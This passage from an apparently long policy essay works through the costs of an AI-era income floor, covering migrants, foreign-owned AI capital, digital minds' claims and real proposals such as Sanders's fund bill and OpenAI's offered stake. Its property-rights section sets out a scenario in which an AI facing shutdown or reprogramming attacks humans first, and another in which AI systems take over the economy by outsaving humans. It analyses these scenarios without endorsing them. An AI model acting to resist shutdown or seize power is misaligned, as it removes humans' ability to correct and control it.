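A migrant may already have a claim to a floor in another country, while a newborn has none. This is a good reason to treat them differently if the other country pays a decent floor, but not if it pays nothing. Steiner's global fund would avoid the problem because everyone on Earth would already be entitled to a payment, so migration would not change *N*. The fund would pay each person $21,000, which is less than half the price of the model country's basket but might buy a decent life where housing is cheap.

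A national floor gives people a strong reason to move to a rich country, so governments may want to make newcomers wait before they receive it. In most countries today, newcomers can live on wages while they wait for benefits. In the model country, a migrant who had to wait five years for the floor would need about $255,000 for basic living costs and would have little chance of earning it, so only the rich could move there without becoming destitute.

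A government could instead give newcomers the basket immediately and let them qualify gradually for anything more. Under the indexing rule that pays the larger of the basket and 10% of output per head, everyone in the model country receives $60,000. Of this, $51,000 is the basket, which covers needs a person has from the day they arrive. The other $9,000 is a share of the country's wealth and could depend on years of residence. If a million people arrived each year and all stayed, their baskets would cost $51 billion in the first year, or 0.085% of output, and $510 billion in the tenth.

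Rules based on residence can also violate existing rights. Alaska's first dividend plan would have paid adults $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for discriminating against newer residents. A country could limit the cost of migration by admitting fewer people, but it would then have to justify excluding them from wealth that comes partly from natural resources nobody made.

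### Countries that own little AI capital

A national floor is worth little in a country whose machines belong to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues include this possibility in their model. Let ζ*K* be the fraction of physical capital that foreigners own and ζ*AI* the fraction of AI software. Before taxes and transfers, residents earn

$$\text{Income} = (1-\zeta_K)\,rK + wH + (1-\zeta_{AI})\,p_{AI}AI$$

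where *r* is the return on capital, *w* the wage for human cognitive work and *p* the price of AI services. Full automation drives labour's share of output towards zero. If foreigners also own nearly all the capital, almost nothing remains for residents, however much the country produces.

Suppose an invented neighbour of the model country produces $100,000 per head after the transition, and a basket there costs $20,000.

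| Invented neighbour, per head | Produced there | Residents keep |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Resource rent | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Income from machines, 90% foreign-owned | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$19,000** |

Even if the government divided its residents' total income equally among them, nobody could afford the basket, yet inequality might look modest. Growiec and colleagues explain that foreign ownership can reduce both residents' total income and measured inequality among them, because the largest incomes go abroad. They add that the effect on residents would be the same if autonomous AI systems kept the income.

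The neighbour could tax profits before they leave the country. A 25% tax on the foreign owners' profits of $81,000 per head would raise $20,250, just enough for the floor. But owners might move the machines elsewhere, or shift the profits abroad on paper by charging local factories high prices for imported software. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect taxes on capital to need international cooperation. They cite an argument that full automation would require a basic income run by a global authority.

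Taxes that are harder to avoid have narrower bases. Owners cannot move land, but taking all the neighbour's resource rent would raise only $5,000 per head. Another proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would base companies' contributions to a capital fund on their domestic sales, so that moving a factory would not reduce the bill. This works well in a country with rich customers. The neighbour probably exports most of its output, and a levy on sales to people who live on floor payments would mostly take back money the government had just paid them.

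The neighbour could also buy shares in foreign companies before the transition. The model of Growiec and colleagues leaves out income from capital that residents own abroad, but Norway's fund already invests in companies worldwide. If income from these shares grew as fast as owners' income in the model country, almost 24-fold, shares earning $840 a year per head before the transition would pay for the $20,000 basket afterwards. At a 5% return, those shares would cost about $17,000 per head. A country whose people live on $2,000 a year could not save that much, so richer countries would need to give it the shares.

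## Claims by digital minds

Growiec and colleagues point out that residents would lose the same income if autonomous AI systems, rather than foreigners, owned the neighbour's machines. The AI systems might also ask for a share of the floor. If digital minds have interests that matter morally, they plausibly have some claim to the resources they depend on. If there were enough of them, meeting even a small claim from each could use up the whole shared pool.

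*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems by observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and an ability to learn. In the median forecast, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in games. The count does not determine whether any of them are conscious, so it does not establish how many have a claim to the resource floor.

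### What could give a digital mind a claim

Many philosophers first ask whether a digital mind is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody knows how to test a computer for this. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence about 2024 language models under each of several theories of consciousness, starting from a one-in-six probability that the models are conscious. The median result ranges from 0.02 under a view based on similarity to living things to 0.57 under one based on cognitive complexity. The paper warns against taking these values too seriously because the starting probability is largely arbitrary. Models have also become far more capable since 2024, which matters a great deal under the cognitive complexity view but hardly at all under the other.

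A government cannot get around this uncertainty by paying a digital mind in proportion to the probability that it is conscious. If the mind costs $500 a year to run, a 2% chance of consciousness would entitle it to $10 a year, enough to run it for about a week.

Agency is another possible basis for claims by digital minds. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to form and act on an idea of what is worth pursuing. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that feels nothing could in principle be a person. They do not think current systems have these powers, and they expect AI systems to gain them only if developers deliberately build them in.

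This view does not depend on the science of consciousness, but applying it would still require telling a real sense of justice from a trained imitation of one. It is also hard to see what a being that feels nothing loses by going without resources. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that people owe one another more than pleasant feelings, because pursuing one's own aims also matters. A floor for such a being would resemble Wendt's, which gives people enough to pursue projects.

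A digital mind that works might claim part of what it produces, as Locke's ploughman does. That assumes it owns itself, which it currently does not under the law. Even if it did, the claim might be worth little. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if companies keep making digital minds for as long as their wages exceed the cost of running them, wages could fall towards that cost. A mind made obsolete by a newer version might earn less than it costs to run.

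Ownership is the easiest basis for a claim to verify, because courts already enforce companies' property rights without asking whether companies are conscious. But it entitles a digital mind only to what it already owns, so it can't justify a resource floor for digital minds that own too little.

### How copying uses up an equal income

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to a basic income as humans do, they could soon exhaust the government's money. A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise, while anyone with enough hardware can copy a mature digital mind almost at once. Digital minds may also live cheaply, because they need no food or bedrooms, and virtual goods cost little. With so many recipients, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

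The model country shows how this could happen. Assume that a digital mind needs $500 a year, an invented figure, while a human needs the $51,000 basket. With *D* digital minds and 100 million humans, the equal share of the $12 trillion resource rent and the cost of meeting everyone's needs are

$$s = \frac{12 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8} + D}, \qquad C = 51{,}000 \times 10^{8} + 500\,D$$

| Digital minds (invented figures) | Equal share | Cost of meeting every need |
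|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $5.1 trillion |
| 135 million | $51,000 | $5.2 trillion |
| 1 billion | $10,909 | $5.6 trillion |
| 10 billion | $1,188 | $10.1 trillion |
| 13.8 billion | $863 | $12 trillion |
| 23.9 billion | $500 | $17.1 trillion |

If there are ten billion digital minds, an equal share of the rent pays for about eight days of a human's basket but gives each digital mind more than twice what it needs. The same rent could meet everyone's needs with $1.9 trillion left over. If there were more than 13.8 billion digital minds, the rent could no longer meet everyone's needs.

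Suppose a country starts with a million digital minds and their number doubles every month. The equal share drops below the human basket after about seven months, compared with 86 years for a human population growing by 1% a year. After 14 months, the rent no longer covers everyone's needs. Even if the government could spend the country's entire output of $60 trillion, it would delay this shortfall by only about three months.

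*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum critique, says that Shulman and Bostrom hardly argue for their claim that digital minds will be cheap to keep. The example depends heavily on this claim. A mind as efficient as a human brain would use about $9 of electricity a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A mind that needed a whole H100 chip, at the rental price of $2.35 an hour, would cost $20,600 a year. The rent left after paying for the human baskets would support only 335 million such minds.

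A floor for digital minds also has to specify how fast they run. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and that subjective time is what counts. Running a mind 1,000 times faster takes roughly 1,000 times the hardware, so it would cost $500,000 per calendar year, and 13.8 million such minds would use up the available rent. A government could also cut costs by running minds at a hundredth of their normal speed, for $5 a year each. Those minds might not feel any worse, but they could hardly take part in a society that moved so much faster.

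Another point in the forum critique is that equal standing doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If humans need more to survive, a government can pay them more without treating digital minds as inferior. This is a good objection to the equal share, though it doesn't help once there are so many minds that nobody's needs can be met in full.

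### Super-beneficiaries

Spending the money where it does the most good would be worse for humans. In the example, $500 buys a year of life for a digital mind or less than four days for a human. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose.

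A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it needs few resources to live. Engineers might also design a super-beneficiary whose pleasures never fade through boredom, or one whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. More controversially, some digital minds might be "super-patients", whose higher moral status makes their interests count for more than a human's.

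Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying among these paths, but as the forum critique points out, a large population does not make any individual more efficient. Limiting the number of digital minds could keep the total cost down, but it would not stop a single super-beneficiary from having the strongest claim to each dollar.

Simple utilitarianism would then require giving everything to the super-beneficiaries and, Shulman and Bostrom add, letting humanity perish if it was no longer useful. A sufficiency threshold protects humans much better. Once a digital mind has enough, it has no special claim to another million dollars, even if it would enjoy the money more than anyone else would. But the threshold protects humans less well when money is short. Crisp, for example, counts both the size of a benefit and the number of recipients, so he might have to help a hundred digital minds that are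 cheap to support before one human who is expensive to support.

Could a government simply put humans first? Shulman and Bostrom test such policies against two principles:

- Substrate non-discrimination: two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences have equal moral status, even if they are made of different materials.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence.

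A perfect digital copy of a conscious human brain would therefore count as much as the original if it had the same experiences. The principles imply much less about ordinary AI systems, which work very differently from brains. According to the critique, someone who thinks only living neurons can produce consciousness could accept the first principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests.

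### Can humans live on 0.01%?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

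In the model country, 0.01% of output is $6 billion a year, or $60 per person. If housing prices rose no further, total output would have to be 850 times larger, at $51,000 trillion, for the compromise to pay for every human's basket.

Even in such a world, the 90% figure needs a strong assumption about how quickly extra resources stop helping people. Suppose every tenfold increase in a person's resources adds the same amount to their well-being. Cutting their resources to a ten-thousandth reverses four of these increases. For this to lower their well-being by only a tenth, they must have started 40 increases above the level at which life has no value, with 10⁴⁰ times the resources. Even two galaxies per person would be far too little.

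The figure is much easier to defend if well-being levels off once people have enough, so the compromise relies on something like a sufficiency threshold. The forum critique suggests that the compromise may make this kind of assumption, and notes that Bostrom had elsewhere doubted it because future inventors might find resource-intensive new ways to make human lives much better.

The bargain would also be hard to keep. If each digital mind had a vote, the ten billion in the model country would have 99% of the votes. Abolishing the human baskets would free $510 a year for each of them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They recognise that many people would object to designing children this way, but reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, as there may be no natural default.

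### Who counts as one recipient?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet, and asks whether this is one agent or eighteen. A treasury paying $500 per agent would owe either $500 or $9,000, depending on the answer.

Suppose an AI company in the model country has three models and a million chips. At any moment it is running 500 million conversations, and its customers can choose among 20,000 characters.

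| One recipient is (invented figures) | Number | Annual cost | How to collect more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 3 | $1,500 | Release many slightly different versions |
| A chip running a model | 1 million | $500 million | Spread the work over more, smaller chips |
| A running copy | 500 million | $250 billion | Start conversations that nobody needs |
| A persona | 20,000 | $10 million | Write new characters |

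*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) examines the philosophical case for each answer. A model is a set of numbers that does not change during a conversation, and it can behave so differently in different conversations that it is hard to attribute one set of desires to it. Chips are also poor candidates, because a single conversation may move from New York to Texas to California and one chip handles many conversations at once.

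A running copy, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected to form a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the written transcript. In one fairly small model, the 101st word or word fragment draws on 64,000 links to earlier ones. Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to stable characters. A persona might exist within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations.

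Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice among these candidates open, and allow that language models could contain minds of several kinds. That is a sensible position in philosophy, but a treasury that sent payments to overlapping recipients would pay for some of them twice.

Digital copies of humans also make it hard to decide who counts as a separate recipient. If someone makes nine digital copies of her own mind and each counts as a new person, her household collects nine extra payments. If exact copies share one payment, she can edit each copy slightly and claim that it is a different person. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person. Even if it isn't at first, two copies that spend a year apart will have different memories and perhaps different friends, and each will need its own hardware.

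People would also deliberately undercount minds if a higher count cost them money. A company that had to pay for every mind it made would call a million running copies one model. Digital minds could also cheat means tests. Arbel and colleagues describe twins who care equally about each other's success, so one can give her assets to the other before a court seizes them. Digital copies with the same goals could similarly move all their savings to one copy while the rest claim to be poor.

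Paying for computing time instead of paying for each digital mind would remove some of these incentives. If the government pays for a certain number of hours at a certain speed, splitting a mind in two brings in no extra money. But a company could still fill its data centres with pointless minds at public expense, so the government would need some control over how many minds companies create.

### Five ways to respond

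The table compares five responses, assuming the model country has ten billion digital minds. For the third response, it also assumes that these minds are copies of ten million originals.

| Response (invented figures) | What each digital mind receives | Annual public cost, including human baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Nothing | $5.1 trillion |
| Floor based on need | $500 | $10.1 trillion |
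| Copies share one entitlement | 50 cents | $5.1 trillion |
| Creators pay | $500 from its creator | $5.1 trillion |
| Property rights without payments | Whatever it earns or owns | $5.1 trillion |

A humans-only floor would follow the usual practice of states, which look after their own citizens better than foreigners in greater need. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups. Closeness is also a weak reason to favour humans, because an AI assistant may be far more involved in a family's life than a stranger on another continent. Excluding a digital copy of a human seems least defensible, because the copy may remember paying taxes towards the floor.

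Paying digital minds according to need treats them better, but it lets their designers determine how much the government spends. A company could build a mind that needs $50,000 a year as easily as one that needs $500. The government could cover only the needs of a standard design, but this would punish more expensive minds for their makers' choices.

If copies had to share one entitlement, copying would bring no extra resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose this idea for elections, where someone who duplicates themselves might have to divide their vote among the copies. A fraction of a vote still counts, but if 1,000 copies split the $500 that each of them needs, each gets 50 cents and cannot run for long. The copies never agreed to share, and they need as much as minds that were never duplicated.

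Making creators pay puts the cost on whoever chose to bring a mind into existence. Some philosophers would assign the cost of having children in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably require a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If such rules would be fair for humans who could reproduce that fast, they may also be fair for digital minds.

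At a 3% return after inflation, a bond that pays $500 a year forever costs $500 / 0.03, or about $16,700. That would deter anyone from creating a billion minds without good reason. But if the cost of running a mind doubles, the bond covers only half of it. If creators got the bond back when a mind ended, they could make money by deleting it, so the bond should not be refundable. A quota controls the total more directly. In the model country it would have to stay below 13.8 billion, and lower still if the government wanted a reserve. However, permits might go to whichever companies could afford them. Neither measure works against creators who operate abroad and send their digital minds in later.

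As a cheap last resort, a government that could not afford to run a mind might save it and restart it when money was available. A human who runs out of food cannot be paused in this way. Arbel and colleagues say that Anthropic has already committed to preserving the weights of its models, the numbers that define them. They point out that this might not preserve the right thing if the individual is a running copy with its own memories.

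### Property rights without payments

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, whether or not they are conscious. The aim is to prevent a war between humans and AI. A company is now free to switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from its own, so a capable system might decide to attack first. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000. Each trade earns each side only 3, but 1,667 trades earn 5,001, which makes peace the better choice.

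The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking would yield. Their argument therefore holds only if the traders are very patient or the gains from trade are larger.

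The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that it fails if human labour loses all its value, though they think this may take longer than many expect. An AI system short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people can work without using chips. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses energy it wants for itself. Human workers in the model country still earn $3 trillion, so some trade continues there, but someone who lives entirely on the floor has little to sell.

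Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that humans could live on income from land and companies instead of labour, and that AI systems would leave that property alone because seizing it would make all property less secure. Assadi compares humans to the residents of Alaska, who own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but then everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next.

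In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, podcast host Daniel Filan objects that AI systems could protect the property of everyone who does useful work and cut out humans, who do none. Assadi replies that each AI system will eventually become obsolete too, so it would not want to establish a rule that excludes those who do no useful work. This reply assumes that AI systems expect to be replaced and cannot upgrade themselves instead. It also assumes gradual progress, since one system that suddenly overtook all the others would have no other system to fear. Assadi puts the chance of AI software rapidly improving itself in this way at 5–10%.

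Neither proposal provides a floor, because an obsolete digital mind without savings would have no claim to the computing time it needs. Votes might help it win public support, but Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights. They would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Humans without property would be no better off, unless the government gave them some beforehand. If Assadi is right about what AI systems will respect, that is a reason to prefer basic capital, which people own, to a payment that depends on taxing someone else.

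*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also presents a case for property and contract rights, but warns that some rights could make AI takeover easier by giving AI systems more legitimate power.

### When AI systems own part of the economy

AI systems could take over an economy without force or theft by saving more of their income than humans do. Suppose they start with 1% of the model country's capital and reinvest everything they earn, so their holdings grow by 5% a year. Human owners spend most of their income, so their holdings grow by only 2% a year. After about 160 years, AI systems own half of all capital.

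If AI systems owned 90% of produced capital in the model country, humans would receive $4.5 trillion from the other 10%, $12 trillion in resource rent, and $3 trillion in wages. That is $195,000 per head, and the human baskets would take 26% of it. If AI systems also owned 90% of the land and other natural resources, human income would fall to $87,000 per head, and the baskets would take 59%.

The government could still tax AIs that own resources, as well as human owners. A tax on resource rent would raise the same amount whoever owned the resources. The floor would then depend less on how much humans own than on whether they still control the tax system.

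### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and environmental features. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by declaring all AI systems non-sentient and forbidding them to own property, marry or serve as company directors.

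The Ohio bill would rule out AI property rights. It would also obstruct the "A-corps" that Arbel and colleagues propose, companies that humans own and AI systems run. These companies would let courts trace an AI system's actions to a human owner and take compensation from a known pool of assets, without deciding whether the system itself is a person.

Declaring that AI systems are not sentient does not change whether they are. A legislature that bans legal personhood for AI could still protect digital minds, just as governments protect animals from cruelty without treating them as legal persons. It could even pay for their computing time, but a digital mind could not go to court if the payments stopped, so a human official or trustee would have to act for it.

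Laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah restrict the legal status of AI systems but don't limit how many anyone may create. If a later legislature repealed these laws after companies had made billions of digital minds, a bond or quota would come too late to keep the number affordable.

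## Testing actual proposals

Companies and politicians, most of them in the United States, have begun to propose payments that would share the wealth from AI. The proposed amounts range from less than the price of a lunch to enough to make everyone rich. The calculations below use a US population of 342 million and assume that a public wealth fund pays out 5% of its value each year. For comparison, the US government's 2025 poverty guideline for someone living alone is $15,650 a year. Paying that much to every American would cost $5.35 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of the country's output.

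### A promise to share extreme profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published an early model, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Signing costs little at the time because such profits seem unlikely.

The proposal's example schedule bases what a company owes on its annual profit as a share of world output. The company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The table assumes world output of $120 trillion and equal payments to 8.3 billion people.

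| One company's annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | $0 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $1.30 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $30 |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | $262 |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.17 trillion | $984 |

The World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day is $1,095 a year. A single company would have to earn more than a fifth of world output for its payments to reach that. But a dollar buys more in poor countries. In India, the line equaled less than $330 a year at the 2021 market exchange rate, so $262 would cover most of it.

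The schedule also collects little when profits are spread across several companies. Ten companies earning $1.2 trillion each would owe $108 billion together, or $13 per person. A single company with the same total profit would owe twenty times as much.

Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause has mostly gone unused, and suggests starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity used by large AI data centres. If American data centres used 200 million megawatt-hours a year, a $5 fee would raise $1 billion, or about $3 per American. Neither scheme guarantees anyone a minimum amount.

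### Five per cent of OpenAI

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomes the idea as a way to spread ownership of the AI economy. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves governments and companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from.

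According to the Free Press Journal, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI has since discussed a more definite offer to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to the US government, but the terms are not final. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values a 5% stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's.

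A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, is about $125 for each American. At a 5% payout, each person would receive $6.23 a year, and a 1% stake would pay $1.25. For a 5% stake to pay everyone $15,650, OpenAI would have to be worth about $2,100 trillion, almost 18 times what the world produces in a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that such a fund is "either based on hype or not nearly enough to cover the damage". These figures make it hard to dispute that the fund would be too small.

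Another objection, from Futurism, is that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. OpenAI's paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, partly answers this by suggesting that the fund could hold diversified, long-term assets. But a gift of OpenAI shares would leave the whole fund invested in one company until the fund's managers sold some of them.

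It is also unclear who would get the money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would prefer to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund. Spreading $42.6 billion over the accounts of about 73 million children would give each child roughly $580 in shares and adults nothing. If the government kept the stake, people might receive no payments at all. Fortune (2026) noted in July that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government and isn't set aside for any specific use.

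### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is far more ambitious. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half. A company with a million shares would issue another million, so an investor who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to match any shares it issued later, including those it gave to employees, with new shares for the Treasury. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

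In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right:

$$\frac{0.05 \times \$7\ \text{trillion}}{342\ \text{million}} \approx \$1{,}023$$

This is about 7% of the poverty guideline. To pay everyone $15,650, the fund would have to grow fifteenfold, to $107 trillion.

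Even the $1,023 is not guaranteed, because the bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value but does not require it to. Congress would also decide how much goes to direct payments and how much to healthcare, education and housing. If it spent half on these services, each person would receive $512 in cash.

The fund might also lack the cash for payouts. Under the bill, payouts must not require selling shares, and fast-growing companies often pay little or nothing in dividends. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, or $205 per American. Its managers could sell shares or use their votes to demand larger dividends, but the bill does not require them to do either.

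Sanders's office responds to the objection that AI companies may be overvalued by saying that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payment would still lose income. The bill bases each year's payout on the average of that year's month-end values, so if share prices halved and stayed there, the payment would drop to $512. If the bill instead used a five-year average, as Alaska does to limit withdrawals from its fund, the first payment after the crash would fall only to about $920.

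Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites as a precedent, shows how unstable a dividend can be. The bill's findings list payments per resident that fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Opponents also expect the bill to discourage investment. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that it would deter innovation and let China take the lead in AI. In the earlier example, where one of ten AI companies succeeds and investors in the other nine get nothing back, taking half of the winner's shares would reduce the average return on $10 billion from $12 billion to $6 billion. This seems like a serious problem for companies that don't exist yet. A smaller stake, or one the government paid for, would do less harm.

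### A basic income if work does not return

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would wait to see whether AI permanently reduces the demand for labour before considering a universal basic income. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that governments should first try to slow job losses, for example with wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that keep their workers. If the losses were large and lasting, governments might fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

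Amodei gives no amounts. Suppose AI companies make $1 trillion a year in profit in the United States and the government takes an extra 20%. The $200 billion would come to $585 for every American. If it went only to a fifth of the labour force, about 34 million people, each would receive about $5,900. Bringing those 34 million people up to the poverty guideline would cost $532 billion, or 53% of the profits.

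Amodei writes of supporting "a significant fraction of the labor force", while a universal payment would also go to children, pensioners and people who still have jobs. A payment to displaced workers alone would insure them against job loss but would not provide a floor for everyone.

Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, acknowledges that the company is "less certain about the right answers" for an economy with unprecedented unemployment. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the framework has three stages. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now, larger unemployment benefits would follow if unemployment reached the level of a recession, and payments like a basic income would begin only if unemployment rose far above that level. Waiting for evidence avoids paying for a disaster that may never happen, but displaced workers may lose their bargaining power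 before the last stage begins, as Huang and Manning fear.

A floor funded by taxes would still depend on company values. Revenue from a capital gains tax falls when share prices do, and investors can postpone the tax by not selling.

### A dividend from computing permits

The largest sums come from the *Plan A* scenario, in which companies pay the American government for permits to run AI hardware and robots. The government pays out most of the fees as a "Citizen's Dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives different figures, with the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035.

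The United States has about 270 million adults, so the $45,000 dividend would cost $12 trillion a year, or 38% of what the country now produces. The $1 million dividend would cost $270 trillion a year, more than twice the world's present output. For half of American output to cover it, the economy would have to grow by about 37% a year from 2026 to 2035. Alexander explains that the dollar amounts adjust for extreme deflation, so they are not a forecast of the numbers on people's bank statements.

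The AI Futures Project calls *Plan A* "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it presents the plan's effects as predictions. The Windfall Trust notes that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about how much automated research will achieve and how fast AI will spread through the economy. If growth is much slower than predicted, the dividend will be much smaller.

The dividend could also fall in a booming economy. Alexander writes that the government pegs it to computing power because most goods become so cheap. Suppose the country's computing power grows tenfold after 2032 while the price per unit falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. A dividend equal to a fixed share of the total value of that computing power would drop from $45,000 to $4,500, well below today's poverty guideline. People might still live comfortably on $4,500 if food and housing also became cheap, but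 housing probably wouldn't.

The next table compares the payments. The assumptions do most of the work, so the amounts are illustrations of scale.

| Proposal | Assumption | Annual payment per recipient | Percentage of $15,650 | Is there a guaranteed amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | One company earns 10% of world output | $262 | 2% | No, a share of profits |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of a company worth $852 billion | $6 | 0.04% | No, a share of one company |
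| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion fund, with the whole payout in cash | $1,023 | 7% | No, although a decent living standard is the aim |
| Amodei's basic income | 20% tax on $1 trillion of profits, shared by everyone | $585 | 4% | Not specified |
| *Plan A* | The scenario's growth forecast for 2032 | $45,000 | 288% | No, it follows computing power |

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to let it release a dangerous product. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's offer of a stake, which became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and $43 billion on a 50% stake.

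Including every leading developer, as Altman wants, would make the government less tempted to favour OpenAI over its rivals, but it would not remove the temptation to be lenient with all of them. Non-voting shares, which Trammell and Ho mention as a possibility, would not remove it either, because the government would still profit from a higher share price.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Sanders's bill contains several safeguards against this. An independent commission would run the fund. Its seven members could not own shares in the companies or work for them within five years of leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

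Under the bill, the fund's representatives on company boards must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicts with the companies' financial interests. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. This duty makes the government less likely to choose profit over safety, but the people in charge of the fund may deliberately reduce the dividend as a result. Someone who needed the dividend for rent would then have a reason to oppose safety rules that would shrink it.

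The same conflict exists in a weaker form when the government taxes companies. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits and still regulates the companies that earn them. Taxing a wide range of businesses makes the government less dependent on any one industry than a fund of AI shares would, which is a point in favour of Amodei's approach.

### Who gets left out?

Sanders justifies the bill by arguing that AI owes its value to "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, music, code and scientific research from many generations. He concludes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth must benefit humanity, but the direct payments would go to "the American people". If the whole world shared the $350 billion a year equally, each person would get $42 instead of the $1,023 that each American would get under the bill.

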